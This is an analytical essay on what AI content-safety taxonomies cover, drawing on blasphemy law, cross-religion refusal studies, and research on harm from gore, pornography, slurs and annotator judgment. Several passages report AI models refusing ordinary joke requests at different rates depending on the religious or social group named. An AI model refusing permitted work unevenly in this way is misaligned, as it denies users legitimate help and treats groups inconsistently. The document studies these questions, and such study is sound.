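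Religions also contradict each other on the points their followers care about most. Christians call Jesus the son of God, which the Quran denies. If every such wound entitled believers to protection, neither Christians nor Muslims could safely state their faith. Mahmood's defenders can answer that ridicule wounds in a way that honest disagreement doesn't. That seems plausible, but someone then has to judge from the tone of a statement whether it is ridicule.

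Even on Mahmood's account, the case for restricting private chats is weak. If an atheist asks a chatbot for a joke about Muhammad and reads it alone, no believer encounters it. Believers can be distressed only by knowing that such jokes exist, which Feinberg calls profound offence. Mahmood's argument is stronger against a chatbot that posts in public.

### What governments have punished

Grok posts publicly on X, and Turkey acted against it partly on religious grounds. On 9 July 2025, a court in Ankara blocked some of its posts. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) cites a legal scholar's figure of about 50 posts and notes that Grok itself remained accessible. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports the authorities' complaint that the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan, the country's founder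 Atatürk and religious values.

*Turkish Court Orders Block On X's Grok For Insulting Leaders* (Buyuk, 2025) quotes a statement that names Atatürk, "our esteemed President" and the Prophet Muhammad as the targets of Grok's insults. According to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X's AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe*, prosecutors relied on laws against insulting state figures and religious beliefs, with penalties of up to four years in prison. The four-year maximum is for insulting the president. Publicly degrading the religious values of part of the population carries at most one year, and only if the act could disturb the peace.

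A statement from Grok's account promised to remove "inappropriate posts" and said that xAI had taken action "to ban hate speech". Grok had also praised Hitler that week, so the statement may have been mainly about that. It fits badly as a reply to Turkey, since neither a president nor a prophet is a group of people, but "hate speech" is the nearest category that most AI companies have.

Turkey was also policing religious expression in other media at the time. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, describes the arrest of staff at a satirical magazine over a cartoon that officials interpreted as showing the Prophet. The magazine replied that the character was a Muslim killed in an Israeli bombardment who had the world's most common name. A new law also let the state's religious authority ban translations of the Quran.

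Some actions against Grok were not about religion. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* reports a second Turkish order, in September, based on national security and public order. Indonesia and Malaysia, which both have laws against insulting religion, blocked Grok in January 2026 because of sexual images.

Recent cases in Pakistan and India show what a company might face there, although neither is reported to involve AI. *Social Media Blasphemy* (Zulqernain, 2026) reports that a Pakistani anti-terrorism court sentenced a man to death for Facebook posts about Muhammad, to life in prison for posts against Allah, and to 25 years for desecrating the Quran. Police had opened the case eight years earlier. As reported, each offence was against a sacred person or object, and no human victim was named. In February 2023, Pakistan also blocked all of Wikipedia for several days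 over content it considered sacrilegious.

Indian law focuses more on the believer. In the Jharkhand High Court's *Faisal Ansari vs The State Of Jharkhand* (2026), a judge granted bail in November to a 21-year-old accused of posting sexually explicit pictures of deities on Instagram. He had been in custody since June. Prosecutors charged him with promoting enmity between groups, deliberately outraging and wounding religious feelings, and publishing obscene material, among other offences. The charges treat the same pictures as hateful, hurtful and indecent. A filter built on most AI taxonomies could also catch the pictures, but only for nudity.

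China protects the nation much as Pakistan protects the Prophet. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that damages the national image or undermines national unity. The same article forbids systems to discriminate by religious belief, which gives believers roughly the protection of a Western hate speech rule. China's 2020 rules for online content in general come closer to the language of sacrilege, forbidding people to "desecrate" the deeds and spirit of heroes and martyrs.

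American companies sometimes protect the revered dead as well, but they justify it by the rights of heirs. In October 2025 users of OpenAI's video generator Sora made crude clips of Martin Luther King Jr. Although OpenAI called the clips "disrespectful", it stopped the tool from depicting him at the request of his estate, and said that public figures and their families should control the use of their likeness. Someone with no organised estate would have a harder time getting the same protection.

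### Religion as a sensitive topic

Google's older PaLM filters had a "Religion & Belief" category but left deployers to decide what to do with the content it labeled, so Google did not have to decide whether blasphemy is wrong. A newspaper might ignore the label, while a school might block everything that carries it.

Newer filters can instead read a policy written by the deployer. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether filters follow such policies. It used Google's Gemini to write five, from very permissive to very strict, and applied all five to the same pairs of images. The most permissive policy expressly allows religious symbols used in ways that some people might find blasphemous. The next most permissive allows a photograph of protesters burning a flag, and forbids the desecration of national symbols only when it comes with a credible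 call to violence, much as resolution 16/18 treats speech about religion. The strictest policy has an entry for "Blasphemy and Heresy" and also forbids pictures of a kiss.

The share of images counted as unsafe ranged from 59 per cent under the strictest policy to none under the most permissive. Piao and colleagues describe these two policies as the most counterintuitive and the third and fourth as closer to widely accepted norms. That description may fit the ban on kissing, but a ban on blasphemy is not unusual, since the Pew Research Center counted 79 countries with blasphemy laws in 2019.

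Safety tests from more religious regions do not always name blasphemy. For *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation*, Ashraf, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted questions from a Chinese dataset and added 3,073 on sensitive subjects in the Arab world, under headings such as politics, human rights and "Cultural Preservation & Social Issues". None of the headings is for blasphemy, although one table describes the whole regional area as "region/religion-specific".

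On the 585 questions about culture and social issues, GPT-4o gave 41 harmful answers (about 7 per cent) and Llama 3 gave 413 (about 71 per cent). Ashraf and colleagues take this to show that GPT-4o aligns well with regional norms and Llama 3 poorly. "Harmful" here therefore includes answers that depart from a region's values, even if they set back no one's interests.

Two features of the study make the gap hard to interpret. First, GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own. Human labellers found harm in only 55 per cent of the Arabic answers it flagged, in a check that covered five of the six risk areas. Second, Ashraf and colleagues judge answers about politics twice, from the government's standpoint and from the opposition's, but apply a single standard to culture because they regard the subject as uncontroversial. An Egyptian atheist or a member of a religious minority might disagree.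 The researchers concede that their two standpoints leave out religious and minority views.

Model developers have since used these categories. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, keeps the regional headings and divides them into 25 narrower ones so that the models' developers can generate more targeted data.

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by African researchers, sets out ten safety categories for ten African languages and English, written after consulting experts on AI governance in Africa. None of the categories is about religion. "Ethical & Moral Risk" is defined as covering manipulation and deception, not sacrilege. The hate category mentions racism, sexism and ethnic attacks, but not attacks on people for their religion.

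No model had an F1 score above 0.17 on the moral category, while the best reached 0.85 on intellectual property. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The moral scores are probably low because deception overlaps with fraud and propaganda, which have their own categories. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether models understand African moral norms.

Some people in these countries do care about blasphemy, even though the list has no religious category. Hausa, one of the ten languages, is widely spoken in northern Nigeria, where a sharia court sentenced a singer to death for blasphemy in 2020 before a higher court ordered a retrial. But Azime and colleagues based their list partly on the usage policies of two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

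### Whether models treat religions alike

In January 2023 an Indian commentator posted screenshots in which ChatGPT told a joke about Krishna but declined to tell one about Jesus or Muhammad, which many Hindus saw as prejudice. A few screenshots can't establish a pattern, because chatbots often give different answers to the same question.

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, ran a controlled version with jokes about believers. They wrote 80 requests, some friendly and some malicious, and swapped the identities of the person telling the joke and the person it was about. Averaged over four models, a Christian's joke about a Muslim met with refusal 73 per cent of the time, and a Muslim's joke about a Christian 60 per cent. The widest religious gap was between Jews and atheists, and it depended on the model:

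| Model | Extra refusals when an atheist jokes about a Jew, compared with the reverse (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.8 |
| Grok 4 | 3.8 |

Only the gaps for Claude and DeepSeek were statistically significant. All five models are now old, and their successors may behave differently.

The results look more like the effect of a rule protecting vulnerable groups than one protecting the sacred. The gap between jokes about the poor and jokes about the rich was larger, at 67.5 points for Claude. Claude's refusal rate was also about 36 points lower when a Muslim was joking about Muslims than when the request named no speaker. That fits a concern about contempt from outsiders. A norm against sacrilege would give insiders less licence, and many blasphemy laws fall hardest on people born into the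 faith.

An earlier study, *Divine LLaMAs* (2024), asked models to attribute emotions to people of various religions. One of the Llama 3 models refused most often for Jewish and Muslim personas, at 7.70 and 7.39 per cent, while the older Llama 2 models almost never refused for non-religious ones. Mentioning a religion was sometimes enough to trigger a refusal.

More recent models also treat religions unevenly when no joke is involved. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that a lifelong follower of one religion felt drawn to another, and asked for their thoughts. They tested all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religious identities, and another model scored each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). On average, the models encouraged people to join Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith or Sikhism and discouraged members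 of those religions from leaving. They were least favourable to atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses. Israelsen and colleagues don't call this bias, since some religions make joining or leaving harder than others do. But the results for atheists and agnostics count against the idea that models trained under secular rules will favour unbelief.

None of these tests includes a request for a joke or an image about a sacred figure, the subject of the Indian complaint. A researcher could ask a model for the same mild joke many times, changing only the name from Krishna to Jesus to Muhammad, and then repeat the test with "a Hindu", "a Christian" and "a Muslim". A difference in the model's responses that appeared only with the sacred names would be hard to explain as concern for believers.

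### What an absent category shows

The people who drafted the main taxonomies may not have had a norm against sacrilege. They may have had one but thought a rule against hate was enough. Or they may have left religion out on principle, because they thought a list of hazards should include only things that can hurt people.

The principle would be a good one, but the same lists are inconsistent with it on sex, since none of their definitions of adult sexual content includes an injury. If distaste is enough to make a sex scene a hazard, it should also be enough for a cartoon of Muhammad, which distresses many people far more. Otherwise, listing the sex scene needs another justification, such as protecting children.

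American law draws a similar line. In *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952), the Supreme Court held that New York could not ban a film for being "sacrilegious", whereas obscenity has no constitutional protection. Drafters who followed the habits of American publishers and film studios would produce these lists without thinking much about religion. This secular default is the most likely explanation, and it could spread to other regions through borrowing, as *AFRIGUARD*'s sources suggest. The lists are therefore a poor match for purity as moral foundations theory defines it, because they cover its sexual part but omit the part about God.

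Hate rules prohibit some of the same speech as blasphemy laws, since people who mock a prophet often mean to insult his followers. But a model that refused a joke about a god even when the joke demeaned no believers would be treating the god as one of the people hate rules protect.

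## Whether the material injures the people who see it

The main taxonomies list sex scenes but not cartoons of Muhammad. This difference would make sense if sex scenes injured the people who read or watch them. A drafter is also right to call gore or swearing a hazard if it sets back somebody's interests. The experiments on moral judgment can't show whether any of this material causes harm, because they measured only perceived harm.

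### Gore

The people who see the most gore are often the content moderators who remove it. They review posts that users or AI systems have reported, sometimes thousands in a shift. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at an international company, about 80 per cent of its moderating staff. Almost a quarter reported moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression.

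Moderators who saw disturbing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than colleagues who saw it weekly or monthly, and they had more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, but it looks more like a threshold, because moderators who saw such content weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who saw it less often.

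The survey had no comparison group from another occupation, and it can't separate the effects of gore from those of the other material moderators see. More than three quarters of respondents had seen hate speech, and a third had seen child sexual abuse material. Half of those who had moved from customer support even said their wellbeing had improved.

AI companies employ red-teamers to provoke models into producing forbidden content. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares their work to content moderation, except that red-teamers must also invent ways to generate the material. A rule against gore is one reason red-teamers see gore, since somebody has to check that the model obeys it.

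Real gore can also affect people who see it in the news. *It matters what you see* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024) reviews studies of Americans after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Following the coverage for six or more hours a day in the week afterwards predicted acute stress better than having been at the bombing. People who saw bloody images more often also had more post-traumatic symptoms six months later, even after adjustment for the amount of coverage they followed. *Media Exposure and Post-traumatic Stress Symptoms* (Robert, Stene and colleagues, 2021) replicates the link between coverage and symptoms in France after the 2015 Paris attacks.

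The largest differences come from Israel. Yamin, Lev-Ari and colleagues (2025, *Social media impact and smartwatch monitoring*) surveyed Jewish Israelis seven to eight weeks after the attacks of 7 October 2023. They analysed responses from 2,341 people who had not been forced from their homes and had no immediate family member killed, injured or abducted. Among those who had watched no news or gory videos in the first week, 7.7 per cent screened positive for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 31.7 per cent of those who had watched more than eight hours of news a day and at least five gory videos.

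Some of that gap probably reflects who chose to watch. Yamin and colleagues had been following a separate group with smartwatches and daily questionnaires, and the people in it who later screened positive had already reported more stress in the week before the attacks. Holman and colleagues found links even among people without earlier mental health problems, but they also describe a cycle in which distress leads to more viewing, which in turn predicts more distress.

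This evidence barely applies to a single gory passage that a reader requests for a horror story. Moderators see disturbing material repeatedly because their job requires it, and the Israelis watched real killings by people who might have attacked them next, whereas a horror reader knows that nobody died. In an experiment that Holman and colleagues describe, participants saw the same gory photographs with or without false Hollywood copyright notices. Thinking the pictures were fake made them less unpleasant, especially for men, although women rated the two versions as equally negative.

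*Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* (Kimble, Flack and colleagues, 2021) comes much closer to the case of the requested passage. The researchers recruited 355 students at four American universities and assigned 319 of them scenes of physical and sexual assault from Toni Morrison's novel *The Bluest Eye*, with the option of reading a milder passage instead. About 96 per cent read the assigned scenes, including 41 of the 42 with probable PTSD.

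Immediately afterwards, the students' average distress was between 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. It fell below 3 within about two days and was around 2 after two weeks. Students who had been assaulted were no more distressed than the others. Students with probable PTSD were more distressed throughout, but their PTSD symptoms had not worsened after two weeks.

This is good evidence that one disturbing passage usually causes brief distress and no lasting injury. The evidence is weaker for the most vulnerable readers, because only 24 students with probable PTSD remained in the final comparison. Most of the scenes were not graphic, so an unusually gruesome passage might have a stronger effect.

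### Pornography and adults

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, reach different conclusions about pornography and aggression. *Effects of violent and nonviolent sexualized media on aggression-related thoughts, feelings, attitudes* (Burnay, Kepes and Bushman, 2021) combined 166 studies with 124,236 participants. The average correlation between seeing sexualised media and aggressive thoughts, feelings, attitudes or behaviour was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3 per cent of the differences between people. The correlation was 0.15 for nonviolent material and 0.25 for material that was also violent. *Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (Ferguson and Hartley, 2020) found no link between nonviolent pornography and sexual aggression, and only a weak one for violent pornography.

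The two teams measured partly different things. Burnay and colleagues included everything from advertisements with scantily dressed women to hard-core pornography, and counted sexist attitudes as well as aggressive acts. Ferguson and Hartley looked only at pornography and sexual aggression, and found that better-designed studies tended to show weaker links between the two.

But the difference in scope doesn't explain everything. Burnay and colleagues checked whether their overall average was inflated because journals prefer positive results, and it held up. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis of 22 studies that found a correlation of 0.28 between pornography and sexual aggression itself.

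Men's pornography use and aggression might be correlated because pornography makes men aggressive, because aggressive men seek it out, or because something else, such as hostility to women, leads to both. Experiments can rule out the last two explanations because researchers decide who watches what. In the experiments that Burnay and colleagues pooled, nonviolent sexualised media had an average correlation of 0.14 with the outcomes measured. However, researchers can't ethically test whether a film leads someone to commit rape, so they measure substitutes, such as electric shocks given to another participant or agreement with myths about rape. Researchers can ask about real assaults in surveys, but they can't establish from the answers what caused the assaults.

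Ferguson and Hartley report that in studies of whole populations, sexual aggression tends to be lower where pornography is more available. These populations differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that pornography prevents assault, but it does make a large harmful effect harder to believe.

The two sides come closest to agreement on violent pornography. *The relationship between pornography use and sexual violence in Australian men* surveyed almost 2,000 heterosexual men about their viewing and any sexual violence they had committed in the previous year. Men who watched violent pornography more often were slightly more likely to report committing such violence, but watching pornography in general made no significant difference. *The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression* treats pornography as a secondary risk factor that adds to the danger from men who are already hostile to women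 or detached about sex, and has little effect on others.

Even in the more worrying meta-analysis, explicitness seems to matter little. For nonviolent material, the correlation was 0.12 when the characters were scantily dressed and 0.17 when their genitals were visible, a small gap given the uncertainty. When Burnay and colleagues compared violent sexual media with violent media that had no sex, the sexual content made no clear difference. Nonviolent material was clearly linked to aggressive behaviour only if it portrayed people negatively, for instance by degrading them.

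If those results are right, a drafter worried about aggression would restrict sexual violence and degradation rather than explicitness. A rule against explicit content prohibits an affectionate love scene described in full detail but permits a scene in which a man humiliates a clothed woman.

Nearly all this research also concerns pictures and film. Burnay and colleagues report a correlation of 0.14 for nonviolent printed media, but that category doesn't separate stories from magazine photographs. Applying the findings to a chatbot's prose therefore takes some guesswork.

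A separate concern is that some adults feel unable to stop using pornography even when it damages their work or relationships. Estimates of how many vary widely with the questionnaire and the sample. A chatbot that writes as many variations as a user requests might make this worse, but a ban on every explicit scene would also restrict people who don't use such material heavily.

### Pornography and minors

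Many children come across pornography without looking for it. *The Role of Technology in the Perpetration of Childhood Sexual Abuse* cites a meta-analysis in which about 20 per cent of people under 18 had seen sexual pictures or videos online without seeking or expecting them. *Analysis of selected digital risks as a basis for developing digital hygiene* cites another in which 12 per cent of those aged 12 to 17 had unwanted exposure.

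Adolescents' reactions to sexually explicit material vary a great deal. *Exposure to Sexually Explicit Materials and Feelings after Exposure among Adolescents* covers 3,364 people aged 11 to 16 in nine European countries who had seen such material. Afterwards, 31 per cent felt upset, 29 per cent felt happy and 40 per cent felt neither. The share who felt upset ranged from 20 per cent in Portugal to 57 per cent in Switzerland. As this report uses the terms, being upset for an afternoon is closer to offence than to harm, but lasting distress would be harm.

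Evidence of longer-term effects is poor. *Exposure to Pornography and Adolescent Sexual Behavior* reviewed 19 studies published since 2010. Five of the eight that examined early sexual debut found a link with pornography, but the reviewers could not say whether one caused the other. The evidence on sexual aggression, pregnancy and other outcomes was conflicting or insufficient. A German survey report, *Pornography in everyday life and sexual education among adolescents*, criticises a larger review of 166 studies on minors because it contains only correlations, many of them contradictory. For example, heavier use was associated with worse school marks in some studies and better marks in others.

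Researchers can't randomly assign 12-year-olds to watch pornography, so they may never get the usual kind of proof that it harms children. The lack of that proof doesn't show that pornography is safe for them. An age limit is a reasonable precaution because pornography upsets a substantial minority of children, and children lose little by waiting a few years. This reasoning doesn't apply to sex education, which children may need before they are adults.

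### Images of real people

Non-consensual sexual images injure the person depicted, whatever their effect on viewers, and some of the people depicted are children. *Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US* asked 2,639 young adults about their childhoods and recorded 335 cases of image-based sexual abuse, about a tenth of them involving a child aged 12 or younger. The respondents grew up before AI image generators were widely available, so the survey can't show how common AI-made images are. But a convincing fake can lead to the same bullying at school or job loss as a real photograph.

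Filmed pornography may also injure its performers, for example if someone coerced them, whereas an invented love scene has none.

### Swear words, slurs and abuse

In *Do Offensive Words Harm People?* (2009), the psychologist Timothy Jay concluded that swearing in public is a common conversational practice that does no obvious harm. He thought universal restrictions misguided because any harm from offensive speech depends on the context. In *The Science of Swearing* (2012), Jay and Kristin Janschewitz reported that their team had recorded more than 10,000 episodes of public swearing and had never seen one lead to violence. That is reassuring about swearing in public, but the recordings would miss most cases of a man swearing at his wife, which usually happen at home.

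In another paper from 2009, Jay suggests that taboo words probably get their emotional force from aversive conditioning, such as when a parent punishes a child for repeating one. If so, the jolt people feel on hearing the word comes from their upbringing and isn't a sign that the word has injured them. He admits that nobody has clearly established how children learn these taboos.

Later research gives some reason for caution about young people. In a 2011 survey of 223 American adolescents, Sarah Coyne and colleagues found that those exposed to more profanity on television and in video games swore more and were more aggressive. Aggressive teenagers may prefer shows and games with more profanity, so the survey doesn't show that the profanity caused the aggression.

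Slurs are different because they are aimed at a group. In *Not "Just Words"*, Fabio Fasoli and colleagues (2016) exposed heterosexual participants to a homophobic slur and found that, unlike other insults, it led them to dehumanise gay men and keep a greater physical distance from them. These were short laboratory experiments, but they suggest that a slur can harm members of the group it targets even when they are not present.

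The evidence is strongest for sustained abuse of a particular person. Mark Bellis and colleagues (2025) combined surveys of 20,687 adults in England and Wales. Those who had suffered verbal abuse as children had 64 per cent higher odds of low mental wellbeing, compared with 52 per cent for physical abuse. The surveys relied on memory and can't prove that the abuse caused the low wellbeing. A profanity filter would miss much of this abuse, because a parent can tell a child that she is worthless without swearing, and it would also block cheerful swearing.

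Rules for AI sometimes confuse vulgar language with harassment. *LLM Safety for Children* (Rath, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) lists "vulgar language" among the harms to children and justifies the entry by pointing to online harassment. That is a reason to restrict harassment, but not to stop a chatbot from swearing about the weather.

### Erotic and romantic chatbots

There is far less research on erotic chatbots than on pornography. Rath and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, tested how often six models would produce material unsuitable for children. Another model played child and adult users in conversations of up to five turns. In the sexual category, a third model judged the replies harmful in 75.4 per cent of conversations with simulated children and 16.7 per cent of those with simulated adults. The six models are now old, and the simulated children and adults made different requests.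 The test measured only what the models wrote, and no child took part, so it can't show that anyone was injured.

Studies of real users are mostly about companionship. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI reported a trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But the participants decided how long to chat, and lonely people may chat more. The researchers assigned personal topics to some participants and impersonal ones to others, but did not assign anyone erotic conversations, so the trial did not test the effect of explicit material.

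In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic roleplay. Many users wrote that they were grieving, and some said that their companion no longer seemed like the same person. They were hurt by losing the erotic content, or the partner they associated with it. Users who write such posts are probably the most attached, but their reaction suggests that dependence on the chatbot can be dangerous even if the content isn't.

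Concerns about decency and harm are harder to separate when minors are involved. In 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversation with a character on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother sued, alleging that the exchanges had been sexualised, that he had become dependent on the character, and that the service had failed to protect him when he wrote about suicide. One death can't show how often such things happen, but if the allegations are true, deleting the explicit passages would have left most of the danger in place.

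Much of the concern about erotic chatbots is about the relationship users form with them. A chatbot that is always available, professes love and discourages its user from seeing friends could harm that person without describing sex. A single explicit story has none of those features. For adults, a rule against explicitness would prohibit the story but allow a chatbot that does all this without sexual content. For children, there are reasons to restrict both.

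### What the evidence would justify

A ban is easiest to defend when the material injures someone who hasn't agreed to it. An age limit makes sense when the likely victim is too young to judge the risk. A warning makes sense when some adults may want to avoid material that others can safely enjoy.

Warnings help less than their supporters hope. *The use of trigger warnings on social media* cites six experiments in which warnings before upsetting material were neither meaningfully helpful nor harmful. Warnings still let people choose whether to look, although nearly all the students warned by Kimble and colleagues went on to read the assault scenes.

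| Material | Who could be injured | Strength of the evidence | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gore, seen often | Moderators, heavy news viewers, families of the dead | Moderate for viewers, but mostly correlations | Age limit and warning; protection for workers |
| Gory fiction requested by an adult | The reader | Weak; distress after one passage is usually brief | Warning at most |
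| Nonviolent erotica for adults | Compulsive users; possibly women, through men's attitudes | Weak and disputed; very little on text | Warning at most |
| Violent pornography for adults | Women whom viewers might assault | Small link, cause unsettled | Warning; a ban only if the link proves causal |
| Pornography seen by minors | The child | Moderate for short-term upset, weak for lasting injury | Age limit |
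| Swear words | Hardly anyone | Little sign of harm | None of the three; an optional filter is enough |
| Slurs and sustained abuse | The person or group targeted | Moderate; strongest for abuse in childhood | Ban on abusing people, with room for quotation and fiction |
| Romantic or erotic companion chatbots | Minors and dependent users | Thin; mostly about the relationship | Age limit and warning, plus safeguards against dependence |
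| Non-consensual sexual images of real people | The person depicted | Strong; does not depend on effects on viewers | Ban |

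## What the people who label content respond to

A content filter learns from examples that annotators have labelled, so it may not match the evidence on injury even if the company's written rules do. Some annotators follow a written policy, as Llama Guard's did, while others give their own opinion of how harmful something is. An annotator who finds nudity indecent may label it harmful, which adds a decency norm to the data even if nobody who drafted the policy holds it.

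### Comments on a thousand images

The most detailed evidence comes from *Just a Strange Pic*, a paper that Wang, Díaz and colleagues at Google presented in 2025. They asked 637 people, recruited online from 30 combinations of gender, generation and ethnicity, to rate AI-generated images. The team took 1,000 pairs of prompts and images from Adversarial Nibbler, a collection of prompts that people wrote to get unsafe pictures out of image generators. Each annotator saw about 50 pairs and rated, from 0 to 4, how harmful the image seemed to them and how harmful other people would find it. Annotators also chose a reason from a list and could add a comment, and they wrote 5,372 comments in all.

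Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to search the text for the six concerns in the revised moral foundations questionnaire. It found moral language in 24.4 per cent of the comments and 7.0 per cent of the prompts, but none in the task instructions. Annotators gave higher harm ratings when their comments used the language of purity (β = 0.85), care (0.79) or equality (0.76). If these coefficients are points on the rating scale, as they probably are, a comment about purity went with a rating nearly a point higher, much as a comment about suffering did. Purity and care were the only concerns linked to lower agreement between annotators, and only slightly (0.04 for each).

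At face value, this supports the view that people record impurity as harm. The prompt words that best predicted purity comments included "nudity", "naked", "revealing" and "religious", so the result is largely about sex and the body.

When an image had several problems, annotators also seemed to tend to comment on the nudity and pass over the stereotype or the violence. Wang and colleagues suggest that nudity is easier to spot, since a picture either shows it or doesn't, whereas a stereotype is a matter of degree. This explanation is plausible and doesn't require a purity norm. The researchers give no count, however, so the pattern is an impression from reading the comments.

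Annotators named disgust, the emotion that moral foundations theory associates with purity, only 13 times, compared with 233 times for fear and 62 for sadness, although some wrote "gross" or "eww" instead. Many of these reactions were to distorted faces and merged bodies that image generators had produced by mistake. Annotators often called such glitches disturbing and sometimes treated them as signs of harm. Gray and Keeney had complained that psychologists confuse the impure with the weird, and harm ratings of AI images seem open to the same confusion.

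### How much the purity result can bear

The classifier that found the purity language does not detect it very accurately. Wang and colleagues tested it on 5,000 Reddit comments that trained people had already labelled. Its F1 score was 0.24 for purity, compared with 0.54 for care. About seven in ten of the comments it flagged for purity did not have that label, and it missed four in five of the comments that people had labelled for purity.

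Random errors of this kind usually make a real link look weaker, so they wouldn't account for the result, but these errors may not be random. In one example, an annotator remarked that an image contained "some nudity", which only describes the picture, and the classifier labelled the remark as purity. If GPT-4o often did this, the finding may show little more than that people who mention nudity rate the image as more harmful.

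A longer version of the paper, *Just a strange pic* (2025), reproduces the form the annotators used. The form listed "it contains sexually explicit content" among the reasons an image might be harmful or offensive, so an annotator who ticked that box was using a category the researchers had supplied. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a nearly identical form and appears to draw on the same round of rating. Its raters first saw a tutorial that presented explicit, violent and biased imagery as types of harm. They then had to click a button marked "Show sensitive content" before each picture.

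The form also combined harm with offence, since annotators rated how "harmful or offensive" each image was. An annotator who found an image revolting but was sure it would injure nobody could truthfully give it the top score. The ratings therefore can't show that annotators believed anyone's interests had been set back.

Wang and colleagues say the task emphasised neutrality, but the form told annotators to draw on their "unique values" and personal experiences, which makes it less surprising that a quarter of the comments were moral. The instructions may also have contained moral language that went undetected, because they were checked with the same classifier, which misses most of what it is meant to detect.

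Comments were optional. A third of the annotators wrote none, while 90 wrote more than 20 each, so a minority may have had a large influence. The data are also correlational. An annotator may rate an image as harmful because it seems impure, or may do so for another reason and then use moral words to explain the score.

Reading the comments by hand would not always show whether an annotator was objecting to indecency or to harm. One annotator wrote of a picture, "This is disgusting-secretaries don't wear this", and asked why it was sexual. That could be a complaint about indecent dress at work or about the demeaning treatment of women, and only the second has a fairly clear victim.

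### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Annotators consistently thought that the images were worse for other people than for themselves. The average ratings, on the scale from 0 to 4, were:

| Annotators | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Latino | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
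| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |

About 79 per cent of annotators gave higher average ratings for others, and only 11 per cent gave higher ratings for themselves.

Some of this gap may come from the wording of the question. It asked how harmful or offensive "any other people" would find the image, and there is nearly always someone more sensitive than the annotator. Still, if annotators were thinking of people like those in the study, they overestimated the reaction. Men's average estimate for others was 1.13, but the women in the study rated the harm to themselves at 0.98.

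Believing that others are at risk makes sense as a precaution. The annotators were adults who had agreed to look at upsetting pictures, and children or survivors of violence might react much worse. Some comments mentioned such people, including one from an annotator who thought an image might trigger post-traumatic stress in witnesses of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Age limits and warnings are based on the same reasoning, which can be correct even when the annotator feels fine.

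The same pattern would appear if annotators judged content immoral and were looking for someone it harmed. Suppose a man thinks a nude picture is wrong, although it does him no harm. The form doesn't let him rate the picture as wrong, so he rates its harm to himself as low and its harm to unnamed other people as high. According to the theory of dyadic completion, he would sincerely perceive those people as harmed. A cautious father thinking about his daughter would give the same two scores.

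The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this gap the third-person effect in 1983, after observing that people expect the media to influence others more than themselves. Albert Gunther found in 1995 that Americans expected this of pornography, and that those who saw a larger difference between its effects on others and on themselves were more likely to support restrictions. People's beliefs about how content affects others can therefore influence what they want to ban, whether or not those beliefs are accurate.

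One image was generated from a prompt containing the n-word, and every non-Black annotator labelled it unsafe, while every Black annotator labelled it safe. A single image can't establish a pattern, but it shows how annotators trying to protect the people most directly affected can misjudge what those people consider unsafe.

Wang and colleagues write that annotators were more consistent about harm to themselves, but their agreement scores are higher for harm to others (0.658 against 0.568). If the figures are right, annotators differed in their own reactions and agreed more about what other people would object to. People behave this way when they know a convention that they don't all share, such as a dress code. But the discrepancy may be an error in the paper, so it is weak evidence.

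The gap was smaller among women than among men. When Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual and gender-related pairs, the difference between men and women fell only from 0.155 to 0.140. Women may have taken the sexual images more personally because many of them showed women, but those images weren't the main cause of the difference.

They don't report how large the self–other gap was for sexual images alone. Researchers could compare it with the gap for violent images and ask annotators whom they were thinking of. A better test would be to tell half the annotators that only the adult who requested the picture will see it. This should remove most of the effect of caution about children from their ratings, while leaving the effect of any purity norm.

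### Swearing and traditional values

An older American study did more to separate beliefs about harm from other values. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five contained swear words but attacked nobody, such as a complaint about how much some mosquito bites hurt. Another five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, and the rest were inoffensive and written in African American English.

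The annotators also answered questions about their values. The correlations with their ratings of offensiveness were:

| Annotator's attitude | Posts with swearing | Anti-Black posts |
|---|---|---|
| Traditionalism | 0.25 | −0.21 |
| Conservative politics | 0.17 | −0.37 |
| Belief that hate speech harms minorities | Not significant | 0.45 |
| Empathy | Not significant | 0.29 |
| Altruism | Not significant | 0.38 |

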